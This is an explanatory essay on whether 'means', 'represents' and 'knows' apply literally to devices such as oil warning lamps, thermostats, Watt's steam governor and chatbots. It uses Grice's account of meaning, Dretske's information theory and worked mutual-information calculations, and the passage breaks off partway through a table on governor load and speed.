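# Literal and metaphorical talk of meaning and representation in control systems, engines and neural networks

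## What do "means", "represents" and "literally" mean?

The habit of describing machines in terms of meaning, knowledge and belief is a subject for the philosophy of language and of mind, for control engineering, and for research on artificial intelligence. Three sentences give its range:

- The dashboard light means that the oil pressure is low.
- The thermostat knows that the room is cold.
- The chatbot believes that Paris is in France.

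Each sentence has the same structure: a device, a verb that people also use of one another, and a clause about conditions outside the device. The devices work quite differently. In a typical car, a switch in the engine's oil passages closes when the pressure falls below a set value, which lights the lamp. In an older thermostat, a strip made of two metals bends as it cools because one metal shrinks more than the other, and when it bends far enough, it closes the contact that starts the furnace. A chatbot, a program that answers in ordinary language, computes how probable each possible next word is given the words so far. After "Paris is a city in", it assigns "France" a very high probability.

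Hardly anyone objects to the sentence about the light, and many people say the one about the thermostat without meaning much by it. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree over the chatbot sentence. Some think it is simply true, some treat it as a handy way of predicting what the program will print, and others think it is a mistake. They disagree partly because "means", "represents" and "literally" each have more than one meaning.

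### Natural and non-natural meaning

Most later discussion starts from the distinction that the British philosopher Paul Grice drew in *Meaning* (1957) between natural meaning, as in "Those spots mean measles," and non-natural meaning, as in "Those three rings mean that the bus is full," said of a conductor's bell signal. Grice gave five tests for telling the two kinds apart.

| Test | The spots (natural) | The rings (non-natural) |
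|---|---|---|
| Can the speaker go on to deny the fact? | No. "They meant measles, but he hadn't got measles" is a contradiction. | Yes. The bus may be half empty because the conductor has made a mistake. |
| Does it follow that something "is meant by" the sign? | No | Yes |
| Does it follow that somebody meant something by it? | No | Yes: the conductor did, or should have |
| Can the words after "mean" go into quotation marks? | No. Spots do not mean "he has measles". | Yes. The rings mean "the bus is full". |
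| Does a sentence beginning "The fact that ..." say roughly the same thing? | Yes. The fact that he has spots means that he has measles. | No. The fact that the bell rang three times may be good evidence of a full bus, but that is a different claim. |

The test of denial matters most for machines. If the patient turns out not to have measles, the spots never meant measles, and the doctor was wrong to say they did. But three rings of the bell still mean that the bus is full, even when it is empty. So a signal with non-natural meaning can be false, while with natural meaning only the person reading the sign can be wrong.

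Grice traced non-natural meaning to what people intend. Roughly, a person means something by a sign when they use it to produce a belief in an audience and intend the audience's recognition of that intention to help produce the belief. Grice compared two ways of letting a husband know about his wife's admirer. A photograph of the pair would arouse the husband's suspicions even if he came across it by accident, so whoever shows it to him means nothing by it in the non-natural sense. A drawing of the same scene works only if the husband takes it as an attempt to tell him something. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005), an oncoming driver flashes her headlights at night, and you conclude that your own lights are off, partly because you see that she intends you to think so.

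An oil light comes on without anyone operating it, and it passes some of the tests for both natural and non-natural meaning. A mechanic can sensibly say "That light means low oil pressure, but the pressure is fine; the switch has failed," and the owner's manual may print the meaning in quotation marks. In these respects the light is like the bell. But a driver who pulls over and says "The fact that the light is on means that we have lost oil pressure" is treating the light like the spots, and is wrong if the switch has failed. Grice did not claim that every use of "mean" falls clearly on one side, and his nearest example to the oil light is the traffic light. He was inclined to count the change to red as non-natural meaning, but found it very unnatural to say that somebody, such as the town corporation, meant by that change that the traffic was to stop. He still thought the case involved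 "some sort of reference to somebody's intentions," which for the oil light would presumably be the intentions of the people who designed the dashboard.

Some philosophers also dispute whether what a natural sign indicates has to be true. *Information Without Truth* (Scarantino and Piccinini, 2010) argues that spots carry natural information about measles, even when the patient doesn't have measles, because spots make measles more probable.

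"Represents" is more ambiguous than "means", because engineers and scientists use it for both of Grice's kinds of meaning, natural and non-natural. In the stricter use, a representation is a state that stands for something else and can do so correctly or incorrectly. Scarantino and Piccinini use the word this way when they treat "to represent" as equivalent to carrying non-natural information. In the looser use, one thing represents another if the two reliably vary together. David Chapman, who once worked in AI, complained about this double use in a reader discussion on the site Meaningness, *Comments on "A billion tiny spooks"* (2015). People say that the angle of a thermostat's metal strip represents the room's temperature, and a short physical chain connects the two. They also say that something in Chapman's head represents the fact that Ouagadougou is the capital of Burkina Faso, a place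 with which he has had almost no causal contact. Chapman thinks the thermostat usage is mostly harmless, but that moving from the first case to the second is a serious confusion. Another commenter answered that a person shut in a room for two weeks would still know the capital on coming out, so the brain must encode it somehow. Several rival theories offer accounts of what a state inside a brain or a device would need in order to represent something in the stricter sense.

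### Literal use, metaphor, dead metaphor and terms of art

A literal ascription is a statement that a system has some property, meant as true in the ordinary sense of the words or in a sense that some field has defined. For example, "The oil pump is turning" is literal even if the pump has seized and the statement is false.

Metaphor is figurative use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaphor* (2011) describes it as speaking of one thing as, and in terms of, another. *MIP* (Pragglejaz Group, 2007) sets out a procedure for deciding whether a particular word is used metaphorically. The analyst settles what the word means in its context, then looks for a more basic meaning that it still has elsewhere, which tends to be more concrete, more bodily or older. The word counts as metaphorical if its meaning in context contrasts with the basic one but can be understood by comparison with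 it. One of the paper's worked examples includes the verb "struggled", said of a politician trying to persuade voters. The verb counts as metaphorical because its basic meaning is the use of physical strength against somebody. By the same reasoning, "struggling" is metaphorical in "The cruise control is struggling with this hill."

Philosophers disagree about what "struggling" means when a sentence describes a cruise control as struggling. On some accounts, the word takes on a new sense for the occasion, and the sentence may be true in that sense. Davidson (1978), in *What Metaphors Mean*, argued instead that the words of a metaphor keep their ordinary meanings, and that the metaphor lies in how the speaker uses them to get the hearer to notice a likeness. On that view, the sentence about the cruise control is false but still worth saying because it draws attention to a likeness.

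A dead metaphor is a former metaphor that has become an ordinary literal use. Davidson's example is that bottles and rivers now literally have mouths, though presumably they once did not. A wrench has jaws in the same way. When the word was first applied to the tool, it made people see a likeness to an animal's bite, but now it is the name of the part. The Pragglejaz procedure would probably still mark "jaws" as metaphorical, since the animal sense is still in use and more basic. The procedure is deliberately inclusive, and marks even the "into" in "marrying into a family". Davidson's distinction is more useful for deciding whether a device really has a property. A wrench really has jaws, and an engineer who says so is speaking literally. Some of the argument about machines is over whether "knows", said of a thermostat, has become literal like "jaws" or is still closer to a live metaphor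 like "struggling".

A term of art is a word to which a field has given a fixed technical meaning, whatever the word's origin. "Information" is the standard case in engineering. In Shannon and Weaver's *The Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1949), the amount of information in a situation is, in the simplest case, the logarithm to base 2 of the number of messages among which the sender is equally free to choose:

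information in bits = log₂(number of possible messages)

A choice between two possible messages is one bit of information, and a choice among sixteen is four. Three on-off relays have eight possible patterns, so they can handle three bits, three times as much as one relay. The definition ignores what the messages are about. Weaver, who wrote the introductory half of the book, imagined a sender choosing between the whole text of the King James Bible and the word "Yes", which is still a choice of one bit. He warned readers not to confuse information in this sense with meaning, since a meaningful message can contain the same amount of information as pure nonsense.

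So "these two messages are equal in information" can be literal and true in the technical sense but false in the ordinary one. Everyday English has the same kind of ambiguity. "He was burned up", another of Davidson's examples, can be true of a man who is furious but has not been burned. Technical senses mislead more easily, because an outsider may not know they exist.

"Knows" has a technical sense too. In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, Halpern and Moses set out a formal framework for what the processors in a computer network know. Under the usual definition in that field, a processor knows a fact if the fact holds in every possible state of the whole system that is compatible with the processor's own internal state. Common knowledge also requires that every processor knows the fact, every processor knows that every processor knows it, and so on without end.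 Halpern and Moses prove that practical systems cannot attain common knowledge in this sense, although in the ordinary sense it is common knowledge that Paris is in France. If a thermostat's contact closes only when the room is cold, then under the technical definition of knowledge, the thermostat knows that the room is cold whenever the contact is closed. That statement is literally true in the technical vocabulary, but it leaves open whether the thermostat knows this in the sense that a cold tenant does.

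### Feedback control

A controller is a device that acts to keep a measured quantity near a set value. Thermostats and cruise controls do this with a feedback loop. Suppose a driver sets the cruise control to 100 kilometres per hour, which is called the reference value. A sensor measures the car's speed, and the controller subtracts the measurement from the reference value to get the error. In the simplest common scheme, proportional control, the controller then opens the throttle beyond its normal position by a constant times the error. This changes the speed, and the loop repeats while the control is on. An outside influence that pushes the measured quantity away from the reference value is called a disturbance, such as a hill for the cruise control or an open window in winter for a thermostat. When the road starts to climb and the car drops to 98, the error rises to 2, so the throttle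 opens further and the engine pulls harder. With proportional control alone, the car will settle slightly below 100 on a long climb, because without an error there would be no extra throttle. Engineers often correct this by adding a term that keeps growing while the error lasts. A room thermostat has a simpler rule, and might switch the heating fully on at 20 degrees and off at 21.

### Neural networks

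An artificial neural network is a large calculation arranged in layers. In a language model, such as the one behind a chatbot, the input is text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token enters as a list of numbers. A standard unit multiplies the numbers that reach it by its weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple function to the sum. The results, called activations, feed the next layer. In ordinary use the weights stay the same, while the network computes new activations for each input. The last layer yields a probability for each token that might come next. Weaver described English this way in 1949: after "in the event", the word "that" is fairly likely and "elephant" very unlikely. The weights start as random numbers, and training changes them. A training program runs the network on existing text, checks what probability it assigned to the token that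 actually came next, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have raised that probability. The usual penalty is the logarithm of one over the probability, so a network that assigned one quarter to the right token has a penalty of 2 bits, and one that assigned a half has a penalty of 1. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens. To produce an answer, a program picks a token according to the final probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Further training, much of it on sample conversations and on ratings of answers, makes it likely that the text after a question will be a useful reply.

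## When is "represents" a sound shorthand for a reliable correlation?

An engineer who writes in a wiring manual that a lit lamp represents low oil pressure usually means only that the lamp tends to be on when the pressure is low and off when it isn't, because a pressure switch connects the two. On this looser, correlational reading, "X represents Y" means only that X varies reliably with Y, through a causal link, within stated conditions. "Represents" is then a literal technical term, and anyone can check the claim by recording when the lamp is lit and comparing that with readings from a pressure gauge.

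The definition requires a causal link to rule out coincidences. In *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983), the philosopher Fred Dretske considers two rooms that both happen to be at 72°F. A thermometer in the first room carries information only about that room. Its reading would change if that room got warmer, but not if the second room did.

The shorthand also depends on the conditions under which the correlation holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of tree rings. Twelve rings mean twelve years if the weather has been normal, but in a very bad season a tree may not grow enough to add a ring. For the oil lamp, one condition is that the ignition is on. In a parked car with the ignition off, the lamp is dark even though there is no oil pressure.

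### Mutual information

"Reliably" is a matter of degree, and mutual information is the standard way to measure it. Shannon and Weaver's simplest case assumes that all the possible messages are equally likely. When they are not, the average uncertainty about a variable Y is its entropy:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

The sum runs over the possible states of Y. Mutual information is this entropy minus whatever uncertainty about Y remains, on average, for someone who knows X:

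I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

"Sensation and Perception", a chapter of Dretske's 1981 book, gives the easy case of a car with a perfect speedometer that can travel at any of a hundred equally likely speeds, from 0 to 99 miles per hour. The speedometer removes all the uncertainty about the car's speed, which is log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. A warning tone that sounds only between 25 and 49 miles per hour narrows the hundred speeds to twenty-five, so hearing it provides 2 bits of information.

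The oil lamp is harder because it makes mistakes and because low pressure is rare. Suppose the pressure is low 2% of the time, and the lamp is on in 95% of low cases and 1% of normal ones. Over 10,000 moments of driving, that gives:

| | Lamp on | Lamp off | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure low | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Pressure normal | 98 | 9,702 | 9,800 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

The lamp is lit in 288 of these moments, and the pressure is low in 190 of them, so the chance of low pressure when the lamp is lit is about 66%. About a third of lit moments are false alarms, even though the lamp is wrong in only 1% of normal cases, because normal cases are so much more common. When the lamp is dark, the chance of low pressure is 10/9,712, or about 0.1%.

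The mutual information then takes four steps:

1. Before anyone looks at the lamp, the uncertainty about the pressure is 0.02 × log₂(1/0.02) + 0.98 × log₂(1/0.98), which is about 0.141 bits.
2. If the lamp is on, the probabilities are 0.66 and 0.34, and the same formula gives 0.925 bits.
3. If the lamp is off, they are 0.001 and 0.999, which gives about 0.012 bits.
4. The lamp is on 2.88% of the time, so the average uncertainty left is 0.0288 × 0.925 + 0.9712 × 0.012, or about 0.038 bits. The mutual information is 0.141 − 0.038, or about 0.103 bits.

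So the lamp removes roughly 73% of the uncertainty about the pressure. Mutual information is an average, and most of the gain comes from the long stretches when the lamp is dark and the driver can be nearly sure that the pressure is normal. When the lamp comes on, the driver is *less* certain about the pressure than before, with 0.925 bits of uncertainty instead of 0.141.

The figures also depend on which cars are in the sample. In a fleet of new cars where the pressure is low only 0.1% of the time, the same lamp and switch would give only about a 9% chance that the pressure is low when the lamp is lit. Someone who says that the lamp "reliably" represents low pressure should be able to say for which cars.

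### Dretske's account of carrying information

Mutual information is an amount, and Dretske wanted an account of what a particular signal is informative about. If one message is that your grandmother has had a stroke and another is that your daughter is getting married, you can average how much information they carry, but there is no average of what they tell you. So Dretske defined the content of single signals. A signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if

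- the probability that s is F, given r and what the receiver already knows, is 1, and
- given only what the receiver already knows, it is less than 1.

A fuel gauge carries the information that there is some fuel left only if that is certain given its reading. By that standard, the lit oil lamp does not carry the information that the pressure is low, because the probability of low pressure when the lamp is lit is only 66%.

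Dretske had three reasons for demanding certainty. First, if the threshold were 0.9, a signal could carry the information that the oil is low (probability 0.91) and the information that the engine is hot (also 0.91) without carrying the information that both are true, since the probability of both might be under 0.9. Second, Dretske held that if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C must carry the information that A, much as a photocopy of a photocopy still shows the original text. With a probability of 0.91 at each link, the probability of A given C can drop below the threshold. Third, if you draw a ball from a bag of 94 red and 6 white ones, you don't know before looking that it is red, and Dretske saw no reason to say that you have the information that it is.

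Critics replied that hardly any real signal meets Dretske's demand for a probability of 1. Suppes, in *Probability and information*, thought the demand mistaken, but not fatal to Dretske's general plan. Scarantino, in *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker* (2015), calls the difficulty the stringency problem. He points out that if children sometimes ring a doorbell and run away, then under this demand the ring doesn't carry the information that there is a visitor at the door.

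Dretske's defence was that every measurement takes some things as fixed. The spring in a voltmeter could weaken or break, but engineers ignore this when they calculate how much information the pointer carries about the voltage. Dretske called the fixed background "channel conditions" and admitted that the choice of what to include is partly pragmatic. If a sound switch and sound wiring count as channel conditions, the lit oil lamp does carry the information that the pressure is low. That seems fair for a lamp that fails once in the life of a car, but it is hard to accept for one that gives a false alarm a third of the time it is lit.

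The weaker accounts don't require certainty. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), mention versions on which a state carries the information that p if it raises the probability of p, and others that use entropy. Scarantino says that a signal carries information about a state of affairs if it changes the probability of that state, given some background data. The amount of information in a single signal is the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old one. The lit lamp carries log₂(0.66/0.02), or about 5 bits, about low pressure. It carries about −1.5 bits about normal pressure, because it makes normal pressure less likely. The lamp adds almost no information for a mechanic who has just read a trustworthy gauge.

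Dretske wanted information to yield knowledge, but Scarantino accepts that information in this weaker sense need not. A driver who believes that the pressure is low because the lamp is lit may well be right, but doesn't thereby know that it is low. Chaining these correlations also remains unsafe, because a lit lamp can make low pressure more likely, and low pressure can make some further fault more likely, without the lamp making that fault more likely. Even so, the weaker version fits the engineer's shorthand better, since requiring certainty would make most ordinary uses of "represents" false, though the shorthand is vague until somebody supplies the error rates.

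### A lamp that is stuck on

Now suppose a wiring fault keeps the lamp on all the time. It is lit in all 10,000 moments, and the pressure is low in 200 of them. The chance of low pressure given a lit lamp is therefore 2%, the same as it was before anyone looked at the lamp. All 0.141 bits of uncertainty remain, so the mutual information is zero. The lamp no longer carries information about the oil pressure on any of these accounts.

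Yet drivers would still say that the light means low oil pressure, as they would with a failed switch. The light keeps this meaning even when the correlation is completely lost, so the meaning can't be the correlation. It presumably comes from the purpose the designers gave the light.

Dretske says much the same about maps. A patch of blue ink means that there is water at a certain place, whether or not there is any, because the symbol was designed to carry that information. Feser (2010), explaining Dretske's views, gives the example of a doorbell that rings because of a fault. People still take the ring to mean that somebody has pushed the button, because doorbells are meant to signal that. Dretske later made function central to a theory of representation.

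In *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998), Bechtel retells an extreme example from the philosopher Ruth Millikan. Engineers build an alarm to detect radiation leaks, but no leak ever happens, so every alarm it gives is false. Millikan holds that the alarms still represent leaks. The frequency of leaks over the instrument's life is zero, so there is no uncertainty for the alarm to reduce, and the mutual information between alarms and leaks is zero.

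The lamp's correlation with the state of the oil can also be the reverse of what its designer intended. If a mechanic wires the lamp backwards, it is on in 5% of low cases and 99% of normal ones. The mutual information is still 0.103 bits, because it doesn't depend on which state of the lamp goes with which state of the oil. A driver who had noticed the mistake could use the lamp as well as before, but one who trusted the manual could ruin the engine.

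### The replacement test

There is a fairly simple way to find out whether a given "represents" is only shorthand for a correlation. Replace the word with the causal claim, and see whether everything that people went on to infer still follows. "The lamp represents low oil pressure, so check the oil" becomes "The lamp is usually on when the pressure is low and seldom on otherwise, because of the pressure switch, so check the oil." Nothing is lost. Other inferences do worse:

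| Inference from "the lamp represents low pressure" | Does it survive? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis: the lamp is on, so the pressure may well be low. | Yes | The probability rises from 2% to 66%. |
| Prediction: if the oil pump fails, the lamp will probably come on. | Yes | The lamp is on in 95% of low cases. |
| Repair: the pressure is low but the lamp is dark, so test the switch, the wire and the bulb. | Yes | These are the links in the causal chain. |
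| Error: the lamp is on and the pressure is fine, so the lamp is wrong. | No | The correlation already includes the 1% of normal cases. Calling them mistakes takes a standard that the lamp has failed to meet. |
| Understanding: something in the car grasps that the oil pressure is low. | No | A switch that closes under a certain pressure is enough for the correlation. |
| Aim: the lamp came on in order to save the engine. | No | The causal claim covers what made the lamp come on, and no purpose appears in it. |

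A mechanic can use the causal claim to work out where to look and how to restore the correlation, but the claim gives no reason to restore it. That reason comes from the lamp's purpose, which is also the basis for saying that the lamp is in error.

In *Feedback Control without Information Processing*, Piccinini also uses repair to distinguish a simple device from one that processes information. The float in a toilet cistern rises with the water and shuts the valve. To fix a faulty mechanism, you change something physical, such as the angle between two arms, and there is no separate information-processing step to correct. A computer controlling the same valve might need only a new program. Brandon Towl suggested in reply that a float stuck in the low position misrepresents the water level, but granted that a physical explanation may be all the plumber needs.

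The phrase that replaces "represents" in the test must be general enough to cover all the cases being explained. Dretske noted that there is usually no point in calling information the cause of something when an ordinary physical property will do. If your friend always gives three quick knocks, a pause and three more, the pattern of knocks explains why you think your friend is at the door. But drivers stop for fuel after seeing gauges of many sizes and shapes, in all sorts of light, and all these sights carry the information that the tank is nearly empty. The phrase "something that varies reliably with the fuel level" covers them all, which a description of one pointer would not.

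Some evidence suggests that specialists are more comfortable with the causal wording. *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences* (Favela and Machery, 2023) reports a survey of 736 psychologists, neuroscientists and philosophers. The participants read about brain recordings, for instance from an area that is active when a person sees faces. They then rated on a seven-point scale whether they would say that the activity represented the faces, carried information about them, responded to them, and so on. They were unsure when to say "represent" and preferred causal descriptions. The survey doesn't establish that neuroscientists could drop "represents" without losing any inferences. Establishing that would require applying the replacement test to each sentence.

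### Correlation is everywhere

The correlational reading counts a great many things as representations. Every effect carries information about its causes, at least in the weaker sense, so a puddle represents rain and a warm bonnet represents a recent drive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Information* (2024) adds that this kind of information is symmetrical. Knowing the oil pressure reduces uncertainty about the lamp by the same 0.103 bits, so the pressure seems to represent the lamp as well. Requiring the thing represented to cause the thing that represents it would stop the pressure from representing the lamp, but the puddle would still represent rain.

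A reliable correlation also doesn't pick out one thing for each signal to represent. The height of a column of mercury in a tube depends on both temperature and air pressure, and according to the *Causal Theories of Mental Content* entry, only the instrument's function determines which of them it measures. The oil lamp also carries information about the pump, the level in the sump and the state of the battery. A proposal to define a controller's model of its surroundings by mutual information has the same problem. Piccinini accepts that if every physical system processes information, the brain does too, but calls that conclusion trivial.

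The best reply is that all this is true but doesn't matter for the shorthand. Everything on earth has a weight, and bathroom scales are still useful. A mechanic wants to know how strongly this lamp varies with the oil pressure, and in which cars, and the answer is just as useful even though puddles vary with rain. Richmond (2023), in a commentary on Favela and Machery's survey, makes the related point that a concept can be useful in science without sorting things into those that fall under it and those that don't. Engineers, for example, apply fluid mechanics to traffic without supposing that traffic is a fluid.

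Dretske went further and welcomed this breadth. In his view, voltmeters and thermometers already have a trace of what makes thoughts be about things, and people differ from these instruments in how they process and use the information they receive.

Anyone who uses "represents" as shorthand for a reliable correlation has to keep to that meaning. In that sense a puddle can represent something too, so the word can't later serve as evidence that a brain area or a computer program has thoughts. The *Biological Information* entry distinguishes two ways of talking about information. When biologists say that differences in gene frequencies carry information about how closely two species are related, they mean only that a biologist can work out one from the other. The mechanic uses "represents" in this way. When biologists say that a monkey's alarm call carries information about a snake, they seem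 to be describing something about the call itself, which would be there whether or not a biologist was listening.

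## Do the arms of a steam engine's governor represent its speed?

The governor that James Watt built for steam engines in the late eighteenth century has a pair of swinging arms that rise and fall with the engine's speed and work a valve in the same machine. A car's oil warning lamp is there for the driver to look at, but the governor's arms would work the valve with nobody present. The governor is therefore a better test than the lamp of whether a device can contain a representation that doesn't depend on someone reading it. Philosophers have argued about the governor since 1995, when Tim van Gelder used it as a model of how minds might work without representations inside them.

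### How the governor works

One steam engine in a mill might drive many looms. Connecting another loom slowed the engine, which disturbed the weaving on all the others unless somebody let in more steam. Watt's governor, which used a technique from windmills, made the adjustment automatically. Its main parts are these:

- The flywheel is the heavy wheel that the engine turns.
- The spindle is an upright shaft that turns at a speed proportional to the flywheel's.
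- Two arms, each with a metal ball at the end, hang from hinges on the spindle and swing outwards and upwards as it turns faster.
- A sleeve slides along the spindle as the arms move, and a linkage connects it to the valve.
- The throttle valve controls how much steam reaches the engine.

When a new loom slows the engine, the arms sink, the valve opens further, and the extra steam makes the engine pull harder. When the engine speeds up, the arms rise and the valve closes a little.

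The equation that van Gelder used for the arms describes a pendulum hanging from a turning shaft. Weinberger (2025), in *Homeostasis and Causal Control*, gives the same one:

d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r (dθ/dt)

Here θ is the angle between an arm and the spindle, ω is the engine's speed, n is the number of turns the spindle makes for each turn of the engine, l is the length of an arm, and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². The left side is the acceleration of the angle. On the right, the first term is the outward effect of the spinning, the second is the pull of gravity back towards the spindle, and the third is friction, whose strength is r. Without friction, the arms would never settle.

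Once the arms have settled, their velocity and acceleration are both zero, which leaves

(nω)² cos θ sin θ = (g/l) sin θ

Unless the arms hang straight down, sin θ is not zero, and dividing by it gives the resting angle:

cos θ = g/(l n²ω²)

The product nω is simply the speed of the spindle. With arms 0.3 m long, g/l is 32.7, so at a spindle speed of 7 radians per second (about 67 turns a minute), cos θ is 32.7/49, or 0.667, and the arms settle at about 48°. Other speeds give other angles:

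| Spindle speed (rad/s) | Resting angle |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0° |
| 6 | 25° |
| 7 | 48° |
| 8 | 59° |
| 9 | 66° |
| 10 | 71° |

A cosine can't be greater than 1, so the formula has no solution below about 5.7 rad/s, where the arms hang straight down. Someone who sees them hanging can tell that the spindle is below that speed, but not how fast it is turning or whether it is turning at all. Above that speed, each resting angle corresponds to exactly one speed, so a mill owner could paint a scale beside the arms and use them as a speedometer. The scale would depend on fixed background conditions, which Dretske called channel conditions, including the strength of gravity. On the Moon, the same arms would settle at about 84° when the spindle turned at 7 rad/s.

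### Van Gelder's arguments and Bechtel's replies

In 1995, many researchers held that thinking is computation, meaning that the brain transforms internal representations in a series of steps. In *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?*, van Gelder imagined a governor built on that plan. It would measure the flywheel's speed, compare it with the desired speed, measure the steam pressure, calculate the change needed, adjust the valve and start again. A number inside it would stand for the engine's speed. Watt's governor does the same job with no calculation and no separate steps, and van Gelder suggested that minds might be more like Watt's governor than like the imaginary one.

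The suggestion depends on denying that the arm angle represents the speed. Van Gelder admitted that it was attractive to think the angle does represent the speed, but called this misleading. In a 1998 reply, Bechtel started from a definition they both accepted, on which a representation is a state that stands in for something else and so enables the system to behave appropriately towards it. Bechtel added that representation involves something represented, a representation and a user, which in the governor are the flywheel's speed, the arm angle and the valve. Calling the valve a user means only that its opening depends on the angle, and that this dependence is why the arms are there.

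Van Gelder's main argument is that the word "representation" explains nothing here, and that standard explanations of the governor do without it. Bechtel answers that an explanation can rely on a representation without using the word. In Van Gelder's own explanation, the arms rise with the speed of the flywheel and close the valve as they rise. The flywheel's speed can't move a valve directly, so Watt added a part that converts the speed into a form a mechanical linkage can respond to. Bechtel says that anyone explaining the governor to a newcomer would begin by pointing out that the angle of the arms registers the speed.

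That shows that the explanation needs the angle to depend on the speed, which van Gelder's explanation already included. If we replace "represents" with "varies with the speed and moves the valve", the newcomer understands the governor equally well. The word makes more difference when something breaks. Suppose the belt driving the spindle snaps. The arms drop, as they would if the engine had almost stopped, so the valve opens wide and the engine races. On Bechtel's account, the arms now misrepresent the engine's speed, but on a purely causal account they are behaving as arms on a stationary spindle do, and we have to appeal to their purpose to call this an error, as we did with the oil lamp.

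Van Gelder also argued that even if the angle correlates with the speed, correlation is not enough for representation. Bechtel agrees, and appeals to the user and to Watt's design for the rest. Weinberger introduces the mathematics of the governor with a bathtub, which also shows how much depends on the design. With the drain open and the tap running, the water rises until it flows out as fast as it flows in. The depth varies with the inflow and, through the pressure at the drain, sets the outflow. The depth therefore links inflow to outflow much as the arm angle links speed to valve, yet few people would say that it represents the inflow. Bechtel could explain the difference by saying that nobody put the water there so that the drain could respond to its depth. But then a tank in a water clock, built so that the depth of its water would regulate the flow, might contain a representation while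 a bathtub with the same equations did not. On this account, the difference lies in the history of the device, which the equations leave out.

Next van Gelder denied that the angle and the speed even correlate properly, because the arms lag behind the engine whenever its speed is changing. Suppose the spindle jumps from 7 to 8 rad/s and stays there. At first the arms are still at 48°, the angle for 7 rad/s. The equation gives them an initial outward acceleration of about 7.4 rad/s². If there is little friction, they reach 59°, the angle for 8 rad/s, in roughly a quarter of a second and then swing past it. Meanwhile the valve is open by the wrong amount for the actual speed. Overcorrection can make the engine's speed rise and fall continually, which engineers call hunting, according to CodeCogs' *engine governors*.

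Bechtel replies that a representation may be late or partly wrong and still be a representation, and this seems right. An ordinary thermometer also takes time to catch up with a change in temperature, yet people still use it to measure temperature. Although the angle alone lags behind the speed, anyone who also knows how fast the angle is changing, and how fast that rate is changing, can solve the equation for the speed whenever the arms are off the vertical. But the valve responds only to the angle, so this extra information doesn't affect the flow of steam.

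Van Gelder thought his deepest argument was that arm angle and engine speed continuously determine each other, a relationship "much more subtle and complex" than representation. Bechtel sees no reason why a state can't stand for something that it also helps to change. A speedometer needle still represents a car's speed when its reading leads the driver to slow down. Van Gelder could answer that the driver looks and then decides, whereas the arms and the engine act on each other all the time.

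The arms and the engine influence each other continuously, but we can still ask what each contributes. At any instant, the engine's speed helps determine how the arms accelerate, and the arms' angle helps determine how the engine's speed changes. In the equation for the arms' acceleration, the engine's speed, ω, is a given number. Weinberger and Colin Allen argued in 2022 that van Gelder had described the governor as though everything in it affected everything else on the same timescale. As Weinberger recounts, they pointed out that the governor's equations already separate different timescales. An engineer can first work out where the arms would settle at a given speed, and then how the engine's speed would change.

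Van Gelder had a broader reason for resisting such a division. Eliasmith (1997), in *Computation and Dynamical Models of Mind*, quotes his view that representation, computation, step-by-step operation and division into specialised parts usually occur together. The governor does not operate in steps, so on this view one would not expect it to have representations either. Bechtel separates these properties. Steam drives the flywheel, spinning lifts the arms and a linkage moves the valve, and each part works on a different physical principle even though they all operate at once. This at least shows that a machine can have distinct parts without operating in steps.

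### What does the word add to the equations?

Even if Bechtel's definition is acceptable and the arms satisfy it, scientists might still be able to explain the governor without mentioning representations. Chemero (2000), in *Anti-Representationalism and the Dynamical Stance*, separates the claim that such systems contain no representations from the claim that scientists can explain them without mentioning any. Opponents of representation had conflated the two. Chemero defines representation by function, applies the definition to several of the models that had inspired these opponents, and finds reason to think the first claim false. He argues that the second might still be true.

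Someone who has the equations, the load and the starting conditions can calculate the angle of the governor's arms at every later moment. Adding that the angle represents the engine's speed changes none of these predictions. Chemero challenges defenders of representation to say what purpose this added claim serves.

A defender of the representational account can begin by replacing the vague claim that "the angle represents the speed" with a list of which angle goes with which speed and how far the valve opens at each angle. The list would be as detailed as the equations because it would come from them, sorted by what each part of the governor does for the others. On this view, the two accounts are compatible because the equations describe the governor's representational structure exactly.

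This answer removes the conflict, but it means accepting that the word "represents" yields no new predictions about this governor. The word might help with other governors, since "represents the speed" would also describe a design with an electrical sensor and a motor, to which the pendulum equation doesn't apply. But "varies with the speed and sets the valve" would describe both designs too, and van Gelder could accept that description without changing his position. He would find it harder to accept that the sensor or the arms could misrepresent the speed.

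The two sides can't settle the matter by examining a governor, because cognitive science has no agreed procedure for detecting representations in a physical system. Looking for a match in structure, where differences inside the device correspond to differences outside it, doesn't single out the angle of the arms. The height of the balls, the position of the sleeve and the opening of the valve correspond to the engine's speed equally well. Requiring that something use the representation rules out only a few candidates. Bechtel cites a definition by Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, on which one thing designates another, relative to some process, if the process takes the first as input and its behaviour depends on the second. The valve takes the angle as input and its behaviour depends on the speed, so the angle designates the speed. By the same definition, the valve's opening designates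 the angle of the arms, relative to the flow of steam. If the valve's opening shouldn't count as a representation, the definition needs to be stricter, and philosophers have proposed several ways to tighten it.

### Matching steam to load

Both sides of the dispute assumed that the governor keeps the engine's speed constant. Weinberger argues that it does not, and that it could not work if it did. Each valve opening corresponds to one arm angle, and each resting angle above the vertical corresponds to one speed. An engine driving more looms needs more steam, so the valve must be further open, which requires lower arms and therefore a lower speed. If the speed stayed the same, the arms would stay at the same angle and the engine would get no extra steam to drive the added looms.

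A second equation makes this exact:

I (dω/dt) = P₁ − P

I is the rotational inertia, or resistance to changes in turning speed, P₁ is the torque (turning force) that the steam supplies, and P is the torque that the load takes up. At a steady speed the two torques are equal. To put numbers on this, suppose that the spindle turns once for each turn of the engine, and that the valve supplies a torque of 300 cos θ − 100 newton metres. Setting this equal to the load gives cos θ = (P + 100)/300, and the formula for the resting angle then gives the speed:

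| Load (N·m) | Resting angle | Speed (rad/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60° | 8.1 |
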